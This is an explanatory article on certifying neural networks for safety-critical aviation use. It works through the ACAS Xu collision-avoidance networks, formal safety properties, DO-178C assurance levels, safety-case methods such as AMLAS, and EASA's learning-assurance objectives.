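# Certifying a Neural Network for Safety-Critical Use

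## What is certified when a neural network is certified?

Certification is a formal finding by a public authority, or a body it recognises, that a product meets the safety rules for a stated use. Airliners need certification before they carry passengers, and many medical devices and industrial machines need it under different rules. These rules developed around mechanical parts, electronics and software that people write line by line. Neural networks fit them awkwardly because nobody writes down what a network should do in each situation. Instead, engineers supply examples, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's outputs match the examples closely enough.

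### How a network computes

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the distance and bearing of another aircraft, and passes them through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1 that receives the inputs 2 and 3 computes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 and passes on 0. The outputs of the last layer are the network's output.

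Training sets the weights, which start out random (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*), so the first answers are poor. A loss function measures how far each answer is from the right one. For each weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the data many times. Once training stops and the weights stay fixed, a network of this kind always gives the same answer to the same input.

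### What the finding covers

In aviation, the finding concerns an aircraft, or a piece of equipment for one, that contains the network. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has a general safety rule for the systems of large aeroplanes. According to the FAA's compliance guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the rule applies to equipment as installed on the aeroplane, and each finding covers only one application for a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft design. The finding also assumes that the manufacturer builds the aeroplane to the approved design and that crews and mechanics follow the approved procedures. A supplier can get separate approval for an "article", such as a collision-avoidance unit, but an applicant must still show that the unit is acceptable as installed in a particular aircraft. The file of weights is never certified on its own.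 An applicant can use a network's good record in one aircraft as evidence in the next application, but must show that the evidence holds there.

Two other things have similar names. One is the private conformity certificate, which a commercial body issues after inspecting a product or a company's processes, to attest that they conform to a published standard. Such a certificate may serve as evidence, but it carries no legal permission unless an authority has recognised the body and the standard for that purpose.

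The other sense comes from machine-learning research. A network has "certified robustness" at an input if someone has proved that no change to the input smaller than a stated size can alter the answer. *CAISAR* (2022), a paper on a software platform for analysing the safety and robustness of AI, cites work with titles such as *Fast and effective robustness certification*. The certificate in that literature is a theorem about a mathematical function. It doesn't establish that the original answer was right, and it doesn't cover the aircraft that uses the network. The two senses are not always kept separate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), for example, counts proofs about a collision-avoidance network among the early attempts at neural network certification. A proof can support an application for certification, but the authority still has to judge whether the proved property is the one that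 safety depends on.

### The collision-avoidance example

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises how to avoid them. Its intended successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. The version for crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, advises climbs and descents, and the version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, adds turns. Neural network safety researchers have studied the turning part of ACAS Xu more than almost any other safety-critical system, because it is small and its correct behaviour is known in unusual detail.

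The designers of ACAS Xu model an encounter as a Markov decision process. At each moment the encounter is in some state, the system picks an action, and the next state follows with a certain probability. Collisions carry a heavy cost and needless alerts a light one. An algorithm then computes a score for every action in every state. Seven numbers describe the state:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), in feet
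- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the heading of one's own aircraft
- ψ, the heading of the intruder relative to one's own
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds
- τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- a_prev, the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak advisories mean turning at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong ones at 3 degrees per second.

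The table holds five scores for each of 120 million states, or 600 million numbers. It takes up over 2 GB, even after the designers reduced it by a factor of 180. According to Julian and colleagues, older avionics could only accommodate a table under 120 MB. Newer computers could hold the table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Memory is still a constraint. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory.

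Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores, and it needed 2.4 MB. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on proving properties of networks, describes a later arrangement of 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each takes the remaining five numbers as input, has 300 ReLU units in six layers, and outputs five scores. If the units are spread evenly over the layers, each network has 13,305 weights and biases. All 45 together fit in less than 3 MB.

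Compressing the table into a network can change the advisory, because the best two scores in a state are often close together and a small numerical error can swap them. With an ordinary loss function, Julian and colleagues' network kept the table's choice in only 72–74% of the states where the table called for a given turn. A loss function that penalised such swaps more heavily raised this to 90–94%, and further tuning improved the accuracy again. In millions of simulated encounters, the finished network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one operational measure. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smoothness, which removes artefacts of the table's coarse grid.

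Whether a departure from the table is a defect depends on what the developer has committed to deliver. Christensen and colleagues require agreement with the table in every state on its grid, and add a correction table to the network to ensure it. This requirement is stricter than good average performance and much easier to check, but a system that meets it also reproduces any errors in the table. The open-source networks they work with are proofs of concept. The full specifications of ACAS Xa and Xu cover state spaces up to ten thousand times larger.

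### From a hazard to an inequality

Engineers begin with what the aircraft has to do, not with the network, and ask what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong. The FAA calls this a functional hazard assessment. In collision avoidance, for example, a wrong advisory could turn the aircraft towards another aircraft or leave it on course for a collision. Engineers use this hazard to define a safety constraint, which is a condition the system's behaviour must meet for the system to be safe. In this case, the system must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, dead ahead and approaching.

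For this to bind the network, somebody has to restate it in terms of the numbers that go in and come out. "Close" and "dead ahead" become ranges. *Reluplex* contains ten constraints in this form, and one of them matches the hazard just described. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory (Julian and colleagues use the opposite sign), so the network must never give COC the lowest score:

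```
For every input with
    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
    −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
    ψ ≥ 3.10
    v_own ≥ 980
    v_int ≥ 960
the scores y must satisfy
    y_COC > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)
```

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, so the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The constraint applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three cover encounters where the last advisory was COC and vertical separation will last at least another minute, so "clear of conflict" may well be correct.

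The inequality differs from the sentence it came from in two ways. First, the angle ψ runs from −π to π, so an intruder at ψ = −3.12 is as nearly head-on as one at ψ = 3.12, but the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 excludes it. The second gap is timing. At these speeds the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn begun at that point would shift the aircraft sideways by roughly 20 feet. If the two are at the same height, an advisory that could have prevented a collision was due much earlier.

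The constraint is still useful, because a network that violated it would be wrong in about the simplest possible case. But passing a list of such checks does not guarantee that aircraft stay safely separated. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that properties of inputs and outputs are not enough, and that a guarantee must also include the aircraft's motion over time. The FAA expects applicants to validate that their requirements are complete and correct before they verify that the design meets them.

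### Severity, failure rates and assurance levels

The amount of evidence an authority wants depends on the worst effect a failure could have. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives each an allowable average probability per flight hour, averaged over the whole life of all aeroplanes of the type. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes how DO-178C, the industry standard for software, ties the same classes to design assurance levels, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives a developer must meet. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this work.

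| Class | Effect on people | Allowed probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the crew | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
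| Minor | Discomfort | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | 0 |

The FAA added the hazardous class to its rule in August 2024, through *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and its classes now match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough estimate the British authority made in the 1960s while working on Concorde. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe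 in service.

It also limits how the number can be used. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The rates are meant for causes that can be controlled statistically, such as the random breakdown of a component. A bad weight produces the same wrong advisory whenever the same inputs occur, so it is a development error. For development errors in complex systems, the FAA relies on the rigour of the process by which developers find and correct them. The assurance level grades that rigour, and nobody has shown by measurement that a level A program fails less than once in a billion hours.

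### Faults, errors and failures

The usual vocabulary for failures, errors and faults comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error and can lie dormant for years.

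Suppose training leaves one of the 45 networks with weights that give COC the lowest score in some narrow range of head-on encounters. The weights contain a fault, which stays dormant until an aircraft has an encounter in that range. The network then computes a wrong set of scores, which is an error. If the unit announces "clear of conflict" because of those scores, the unit has failed. If another component catches the wrong scores first, the error never reaches the pilot. Aviation documents use "error" differently, to mean a mistake by a person, including a mistake in requirements or design. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, such a mistake introduces a fault.

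A system can fully meet its specification and still fail if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The missing half of the head-on range is a small example. A network could pass the written check and yet give the wrong advisory at ψ = −3.12.

Avižienis and colleagues group the ways of making a system dependable under four headings:

- Fault prevention keeps faults from getting in, for example by controls on how engineers generate the training data.
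- Fault removal finds faults that are present and corrects them.
- Fault tolerance avoids failure although a fault remains, as when a second component overrides a bad advisory.
- Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will show themselves and with what consequences.

Fault prevention and tolerance give a system the ability to deliver a service that people can trust, while fault removal and forecasting are used to justify confidence in that ability. Removal alone justifies little confidence. If a developer finds and corrects ten faults, nobody knows how many remain, and whatever caused those ten may have caused others. Retraining the network to correct one fault can also introduce another.

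A manufacturer that wants to put the 45 networks into an aircraft may have carried out the hazard assessment, written its constraints in words and as inequalities, searched the networks for violations, and corrected every one it found. The authority must still determine whether the aircraft is acceptably safe with those networks on board.

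## What must still be argued once constraints are set and known faults removed?

The authority has to decide whether the collision-avoidance unit will be safe in service, including in encounters nobody tried, but a record of corrected faults covers only the search and its results. The manufacturer must therefore give reasons to believe that the search would have found a hazardous fault if there was one, that whatever caused the known faults has not caused others that remain, that the corrections did not make the network's behavior worse elsewhere, and that the constraints describe what safety depends on. It must also explain why any faults that may remain would not hurt anyone.

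### Why a repair proves less in a network

Conventional software has the same gap, but an engineer can usually trace a wrong output to a cause, such as a "less than" sign in place of a "greater than" sign. After correcting the line, she can read the program to find which other situations use it. In one of the ACAS Xu networks, some 13,000 weights and biases together produce each advisory, and no single weight represents "head-on encounter". Retraining corrects a wrong advisory by slightly shifting many weights, which also affect the advisories for other encounters.

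The ReLU unit from the earlier example, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, shows how correcting one error can introduce another. It outputs 0 for the inputs 2 and 3. Suppose the correct output is positive. Raising the bias to 2.5 makes the sum 0.5 and corrects the error. But for the inputs 1 and 2, where 0 was correct, the same change raises the sum from −0.5 to 1, so the unit's output is now wrong.

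A network with thousands of weights has more ways to correct one answer without spoiling another, and training often finds one that works for the examples in its data. But nothing prevents that change from altering the network's answers to inputs outside the data. Developers also find it hard to see how to change a model to solve a problem found in testing, as Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method for building safety cases.

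### Twenty errors in ten thousand tests

Suppose the manufacturer draws 10,000 encounters at random from a realistic simulation of air traffic, and the network gives a wrong advisory in 20 of them. That suggests an error rate of about 0.2%. The engineers add the 20 encounters to the training data with the correct advisories and retrain the network, which then passes all of the same 10,000 tests.

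The retrained network could have produced this result in two ways. It may have learnt what the 20 encounters had in common, perhaps a fast intruder crossing from behind, and now handle every encounter of that kind. Or it may have fitted only the 20 examples and their close neighbours, and still get nearly 2,000 encounters in a million wrong. The other 9,980 tests can't show which happened. The old network passed all of them, so they contain none of the situations in which it failed. They are still worth repeating, because they may reveal new damage from the retraining.

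Fresh test cases would show whether the network has merely memorised the 20 errors it was retrained on. If it has, another 10,000 random encounters should produce about 20 new errors, and the chance of seeing none is roughly two in a billion. The fresh set is less likely to reveal rarer faults. A network that errs once in 100,000 encounters would pass it about nine times in ten. If the engineers use errors from the fresh set for another round of training, they need a third set to test the result.

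Hawkins and colleagues want developers to have no access to the data used for final verification. Developers who are given a failing example can always find a model that avoids that failure, but that model may be no better at handling other examples of the same kind.

### Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria

A perfect test score therefore needs an explanation of what it supports and why. A safety case gives that explanation as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In 2003, when most networks in safety-critical systems only advised people, Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* proposed an outline of such an argument for neural networks. It used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation that many industries use for safety cases.

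GSN has a small set of symbols. A goal is a claim that needs support, and a strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. A context fixes the meaning of a claim or the conditions under which it holds. Written out as text, the main part of the York argument looks like this:

```
G1  The network is acceptably safe for a specified function
    in its safety-critical setting
 |      C1  the type of network
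 |      C2  the requirements that its use must meet
 |      C3  "acceptably safe" depends on meeting the criteria
 |
S1  Argue over the key safety criteria
 |
 +-- G2  The network maps inputs to outputs correctly
 |      C4  the mapping may cover all or part of the target function
 |
 +-- G3  Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable
 |
 +-- G4  It tolerates faults in its inputs
 |      C6  a fault is an input outside the specified set
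 |
 +-- G5  It creates no hazardous outputs
        C7  a hazardous output lies outside a specified set
            or target function
```

Another context, C5, extends the argument to known and unknown inputs. In a finished case, each branch ends in a "solution", an item of evidence such as a proof or a test report. The notation also has symbols for assumptions and justifications, so that a reader can see where the argument depends on judgement. A diamond under a goal means that it still needs support, and Kurd and Kelly leave the detailed support for their criteria to later work. For the collision-avoidance unit, a manufacturer might add the goal "clear of conflict never has the lowest score in the stated head-on range" under G2 and attach a proof.

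G2 requires that the network compute the intended function. Kurd and Kelly want an analysis of the weights and structure that explains what the network does, and they don't consider input-output tests sufficient. G3 requires that valid answers stay valid when the network learns something new. The repaired network in the example could violate this goal. G4 requires that the network detect and suppress bad inputs or remain safe when it receives them, though Kurd and Kelly consider this goal optional in some applications. G5 requires that outputs be harmless for any input, which a simple limit on the outputs may achieve.

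The same researchers later went through the faults that each criterion should cover and the failure modes, which are the ways an observer would notice those faults.

| Criterion | Faults | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| G2, correct mapping | A weight has a wrong value; the layout of the network cannot represent the function; units activate when they should not, or fail to; connections are missing or misplaced | A valid input gives an unwanted output that may lead to a hazard; the output jumps during a series of inputs |
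| G3, predictable and repeatable behaviour | Learning changes a weight and turns a safe output into a hazardous one; an added unit exceeds the memory; internal changes make the response too slow; an unsuitable algorithm or structure leaves training examples unlearnt | An input that used to give a safe output now gives a hazardous one; memory overflows; the answer comes too late; training cannot finish in the time available |
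| G4, tolerance of bad inputs | The input lies outside the valid range | The output is hazardous, missing or outside the safe region |
| G5, no hazardous outputs | Any fault in the network, for any input | As for G4 |

Engineers can easily overlook an output that jumps between advisories when they test one encounter at a time. A network that alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" as the intruder approaches may give a defensible advisory at each moment and still leave the aircraft flying almost straight ahead.

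The criteria also have gaps. No goal deals directly with the training and test data, although Kurd and Kelly list unrepresentative data among the problems that any safety case for a network must overcome. Context C7 defines "hazardous" in terms of a specified set of outputs, so any gap in the specification, such as the missing half of the head-on range, is also a gap in G5.

### Certifying part of a function

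Context C4 allows the network to cover only part of its target function. Analysis may never show that a network has learnt the whole function, because people choose networks for tasks they can't fully specify. Kurd and Kelly consider a subset of the function more realistic, provided that developers can identify and mitigate all the hazards within it. On this view, an authority could certify a safe network even if it hadn't learnt the whole function.

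Whether approval can be limited to a subset of situations depends on what happens outside that subset. A network that recommends settings for a machine can often decline to answer, and the operator carries on as before. If a collision-avoidance network declines to answer, the two aircraft stay on course for each other. A manufacturer that wanted approval only for crossing encounters, for example, would need a reliable way to recognise other encounters and a second system to handle them, and the safety case would have to cover both.

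### The W-shaped lifecycle

To get the analysis that G2 requires, the York researchers turned to "hybrid" networks, in which engineers can translate rules into weights and weights back into rules. Their development lifecycle has the shape of a W. Its upper level holds readable rules, its lower level is where the network learns, and translation between the two takes place in the middle. (EASA has a W-shaped process of its own, built around data and training.) Hazard analysis enters at four points:

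1. Experts write down what they know as rules, which may be incomplete or wrong. Preliminary hazard identification asks what could go wrong in the real world if a system followed them.
2. Before anyone puts the rules into a network, functional hazard analysis examines how each rule could contribute to a hazard. Engineers may add rules that rule out a particular hazard, or prepare extra training data for a critical one.
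3. The network then learns from data and may change both its weights and its structure. Between rounds of training, engineers extract the current rules and check them for hazards. They can correct a rule by hand or steer the training with new examples. This is the preliminary system safety assessment.
4. Once this phase of learning ends, a further functional hazard analysis determines how far the rules may still change. Engineers build those limits into the network before it goes down the second stroke of the W, where its structure stays fixed and only its weights adapt.

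The method's main attraction is its third step, where an engineer who finds a hazardous rule can see the whole class of situations it covers, which the 20 failing encounters did not reveal. The method works only if the network is simple enough for people to read the extracted rules. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes a constrained network of this kind, which can keep learning within fixed bounds. An ordinary ReLU network also breaks down into rules, one for each pattern of active and inactive units, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, but the rest are still too many for anyone to read.

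### Is process evidence weak?

The criteria reflect the York researchers' view that certification needs product arguments and that process arguments are weak. A process argument is that developers followed certain steps, such as reviewing the code or documenting each phase. A product argument is about the finished network, for example that it never gives a particular output in a particular range. The researchers criticised an earlier set of certification requirements for networks because it covered topics such as team management and coding without explaining how they made the network's behaviour safer.

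Their view is somewhat stronger because training starts from random weights. A team can follow the same procedure twice, with the same data and paperwork, and get two different networks. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who train many candidates and find that each is distinct. If one candidate has a dangerous weakness in head-on encounters and another doesn't, nobody can tell which is which from a record of the procedure, so somebody has to examine the networks themselves.

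But the 20 repaired errors support the opposite conclusion. "The network passed 10,000 out of 10,000 tests" is product evidence, but its value depends on facts about the process: who chose the tests, whether the developers saw them, and what happened after the first run. A mathematical proof depends less on this history because it covers every input in a range, regardless of how the weights were produced. The assessor must still trust the software that produced the proof and check that the proof used the same weights as the network in the aircraft.

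Kurd and Kelly acknowledged in 2003 that the two kinds of argument might be closely coupled. In later guidance from York, Hawkins and colleagues go further. They rely on verification to show that the model meets its safety requirements, but also call for assurance about how developers handled the data and training, as with more traditional software. Aviation has long relied on process evidence to address development errors, though the FAA has questioned that approach for neural networks. Process evidence alone can't show that a network is safe, but an assessor needs it to judge how far to trust the test results.

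### AMLAS, stage by stage

The York guidance, AMLAS, combines both kinds of evidence in six stages. Each stage produces documents or data and supplies a GSN pattern with blanks that developers fill in for their own system. AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and then stop learning. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

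**Scoping** sets the component's safety requirements in terms that do not depend on machine learning. The team first decides how many missed signs it can tolerate per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It then considers how many signs the car will meet, how many camera frames show each one and how quickly the car can brake. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, report a non-existent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

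A 95% detection requirement is only safe if it applies to each sign separately. A detector that finds the same 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never detects the twentieth reaches 95% over all frames, but the car drives through one stop sign in 20. A detector that misses every sign in one frame out of 20 also reaches 95%, but this does little harm because the car has many chances to detect each sign. AMLAS does not check the hazard analysis behind these requirements. In the argument, the correctness of that analysis is an assumption that the safety case for the whole car has to support.

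**Requirements assurance** turns the result into requirements developers can measure on a model. It must produce a justification for this translation and the results of checking it, usually by expert review or simulation. In the example, the model must maintain a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

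Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. For one type of sign, average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 1. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, scores 0.90. It would meet the new requirement but not the 95% requirement from which the new one was derived. The numbers are only illustrative, but AMLAS has a goal of showing that the model's requirements are a valid development of the component's, and an assessor who did this calculation would have to reject that claim.

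**Data management** produces the data requirements, a report justifying them, the data sets, a log of how the team made the data sets, and the results of checking them. The data must be complete, accurate, balanced and relevant to the place where the network will be used. The six conditions in the stop-sign example can combine in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways, and the data should include every viable combination. The hypothetical team has pictures from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so it removes the irrelevant signs. It also has too few pictures of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones.

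Developers use one data set for training and a separate one for comparing candidate models. A third, the verification set, stays hidden from them. The people who collect it try to break the model and include many difficult cases. This helps expose weaknesses, but it also means that the failure rate on the verification set does not estimate the failure rate on the road.

**Model learning** produces the chosen model, the results of the developers' own tests and a log of their decisions. Several candidates may meet all the requirements, with one missing fewer signs and another raising fewer false alarms, so the developers must record in the log why they chose the one they did.

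**Verification** checks each requirement with at least one test or mathematical proof. The team records the results and logs how it kept the work independent of development. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence for more critical models, which may mean using a different team or organisation. Anyone who uses a proof must also justify that the proved property captures the requirement's intent. In the stop-sign example, the verifiers add artificial fog to images and find that average precision falls below 0.90 at a level of 0.5 on the scale of their fog model. This result supports the safety case only if fog on the real roads stays below that level.

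**Deployment** covers the step from the developers' computers to the hardware in the car. In the 2021 version, engineers had to predict the errors the model would make, log them and show that the rest of the system could handle them. In the 2025 version, they mainly produce a log of assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings, a report on whether the real platform matches them, and the plan and results of integration tests. They must also show that someone will notice and deal with assumptions that stop being true in service. In the example, the car needs a lighter software library than the one the developers used. The lighter library stores the weights less precisely, so the team has to run the verification again on the target hardware.

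Under AMLAS, teams should return to earlier stages when they find problems. If the 20 errors turn up in the developers' own tests, retraining is normal. If they turn up in verification and the developers receive the failing cases, those cases are no longer hidden, and the team needs new hidden cases before it can rely on the verification result.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, to emergency braking for pedestrians and to wildfire alerts from images. Paterson and colleagues see these studies as some evidence that the method is applicable, and are still evaluating how effective it is. They also say that nobody has settled how to define precise safety metrics for a model, or how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds. Other kinds of learning need changes to the method. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and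 error from a reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) points out that the reward developers choose in the learning stage influences which situations the system explores, and therefore what data it gets.

### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

People who write a safety case know what it has to conclude, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The best-known critic, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stresses in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) how much certification regimes differ in the evidence they require and in how they reach a decision. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she sees in safety cases. The bias may also spread to the regulator. As Andrew Rae summarised her objection on a mailing list for safety engineers,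 an official who reads a well-built argument may adopt its writers' mindset instead of acting as their adversary.

The standard example of an inadequate safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. He found it was essentially a paperwork exercise, and wanted safety cases to be about managing risk instead of assuming safety.

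Even supporters of safety cases accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom also worked on AMLAS, do so while rejecting some other criticisms as resting on false premises, for example that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

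One reply is that independent assessors correct for the bias. When Rae passed on Leveson's objection, Ladkin asked in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014) why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to a later thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that assessors work in much the same way whether or not the rules call for a safety case, and that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. This is the experience of a few practitioners, not a controlled comparison. Habli and colleagues point out that one can ask of any safety activity whether it works and is worth the cost. To assess a network, an assessor also needs its training history and, ideally, test cases of their own, because someone who reads only "10,000 out of 10,000" in the finished argument can't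 discover that the first run had 20 errors.

Another remedy is to write the objections into the case. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". In the example, the defeater would be that the failing tests went into the training data, and the manufacturer would have to answer it with fresh tests before the claim could be accepted. But a team that has overlooked a danger will probably leave it out of its list of objections too. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) reports that some researchers now use language models to generate defeaters. This might add objections the team missed, but someone still has to judge which of them matter.

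Teams can also decide in advance what counts as good enough. Hawkins and colleagues want the system's safety requirements to include explicit criteria for acceptable risk, drawn from existing systems, standards or domain experts. It helps to set an absolute limit on risk as well as a duty to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. A detector that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build at a reasonable cost, and still be too dangerous for a driverless car. If the duty were the only requirement, a team could get that detector approved by arguing that it had done its best. A limit agreed before testing makes that harder, provided nobody moves it after seeing the results.

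None of this gives a numerical measure of confidence in the whole argument. Some researchers have proposed methods for calculating one from the parts of a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. Their proponents had mostly offered a single example that produced a plausible answer, and had seldom tested the methods by experiment or against past cases.

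## How is it shown that faults were prevented in the data and training?

To argue that the cause of the 20 errors did not produce other faults, a manufacturer must show where the examples came from, who decided the right answers, how the team trained the network and what they checked along the way. In aviation, makers of ordinary software have long been asked for this kind of evidence.

### Traces, reviews and coverage

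Under DO-178C, developers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, refine those into low-level requirements, and write the code from them. They record trace links between these layers in both directions, so an assessor can follow a requirement to the code that implements it or a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Code that no requirement justifies should not be there. Reviewers check each layer against the one above. At stricter assurance levels, more of the checks must be done by someone other than the author.

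Developers also write the tests from the requirements. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests executed. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "if the intruder is close and approaching, give an alert", three tests satisfy level A: an intruder that is close and approaching, one that is close but moving away, and one that is approaching but far off.

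Coverage can also reveal behaviour that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer has left in a debugging branch that silences the alert at one particular heading. No requirement mentions that heading, so the tests probably never reach the branch. The coverage report lists it as unexecuted, and somebody has to explain or remove it.

### Full coverage from one test

Most of the code for a ReLU network is a loop like this one:

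```
for each unit j in the layer:
    s = bias[j]
    for each input i:
        s = s + weight[j][i] × x[i]
    if s > 0:
        output[j] = s
    else:
        output[j] = 0
```

A single encounter runs every line of the program. The decision "s > 0" appears once in the code, but the program makes it 300 times in one of the collision-avoidance networks, and almost any input makes some of the sums positive and others negative. One run therefore produces both outcomes, and because the decision contains only one condition, this test also meets the level A rule. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give the same reason why coverage loses its value: every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, and one test case can reach 100% coverage.

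An engineer could replace all 13,305 weights and biases with random numbers, and the test would probably still reach 100% coverage. Any unintended behaviour is in those numbers, but coverage only measures the loop that uses them. Counting the patterns of active and inactive units would distinguish between inputs, but there are far too many patterns to test or read.

Traces and reviews break down at the same point. A reviewer can check the loop, but she can't tell whether a weight of −0.37 is correct, because no requirement corresponds to that weight. The committee that is drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation describes this gap in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025): in ordinary software, people can trace source code to functional requirements, while the machine develops the detailed design of a network and nobody can trace it directly to what the function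 needs. (EUROCAE is the European body for aviation equipment standards.)

### Learning assurance and the W

EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, sets out. Level 1 systems assist people and level 2 systems work in a team with them. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, learning assurance consists of the planned and systematic actions an applicant uses to show, with adequate confidence, that it has identified and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise sufficiently and be robust.

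"Errors" here include process mistakes, such as a mislabeled image. Correcting the label before training keeps a fault out of the weights. Much of what EASA calls correction therefore prevents faults in the finished network.

EASA arranges the work in the shape of a W. The first downward stroke runs from requirements through data to training, and the next stroke up verifies the trained model. The second V turns that model into software or hardware for the aircraft and verifies the result. Ordinary development assurance continues alongside for everything that doesn't learn. Each step has numbered objectives:

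| Step | Fault it should keep out | Objectives | Records to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A safety constraint never reaches the network | DA-01, DA-02, DA-07 | Learning assurance plan; validated requirements |
| Operational design domain | Conditions that the aircraft will meet are missing | DA-03, DA-07 | Parameters, ranges and dependencies; expert review |
| Data collection | Examples are biased, irrelevant or absent | DA-04, DM-01, DM-07 | Data quality requirements; list of sources; analysis of gaps |
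| Labelling | The examples teach wrong answers | DM-02 | Labelling rules; results of label checks |
| Data preparation | Cleaning or scaling destroys information | DM-03 to DM-05, DM-07 | List of operations; trace back to the source data |
| Splitting | Test examples resemble training examples too closely | DM-06, DM-07 | Allocation of the data; independence check |
| Training set-up | The team adjusts its criteria to fit the result | LM-01 to LM-04 | Model description; metrics and acceptable levels; status of the tools |
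| Training | The network memorises, or a good result is luck | LM-05 to LM-07, LM-11 | Training curves; validation results; repeated runs |
| Model verification | A weakness goes unnoticed | LM-08 to LM-10, LM-12 to LM-16 | Test, stability and robustness results; coverage of requirements |
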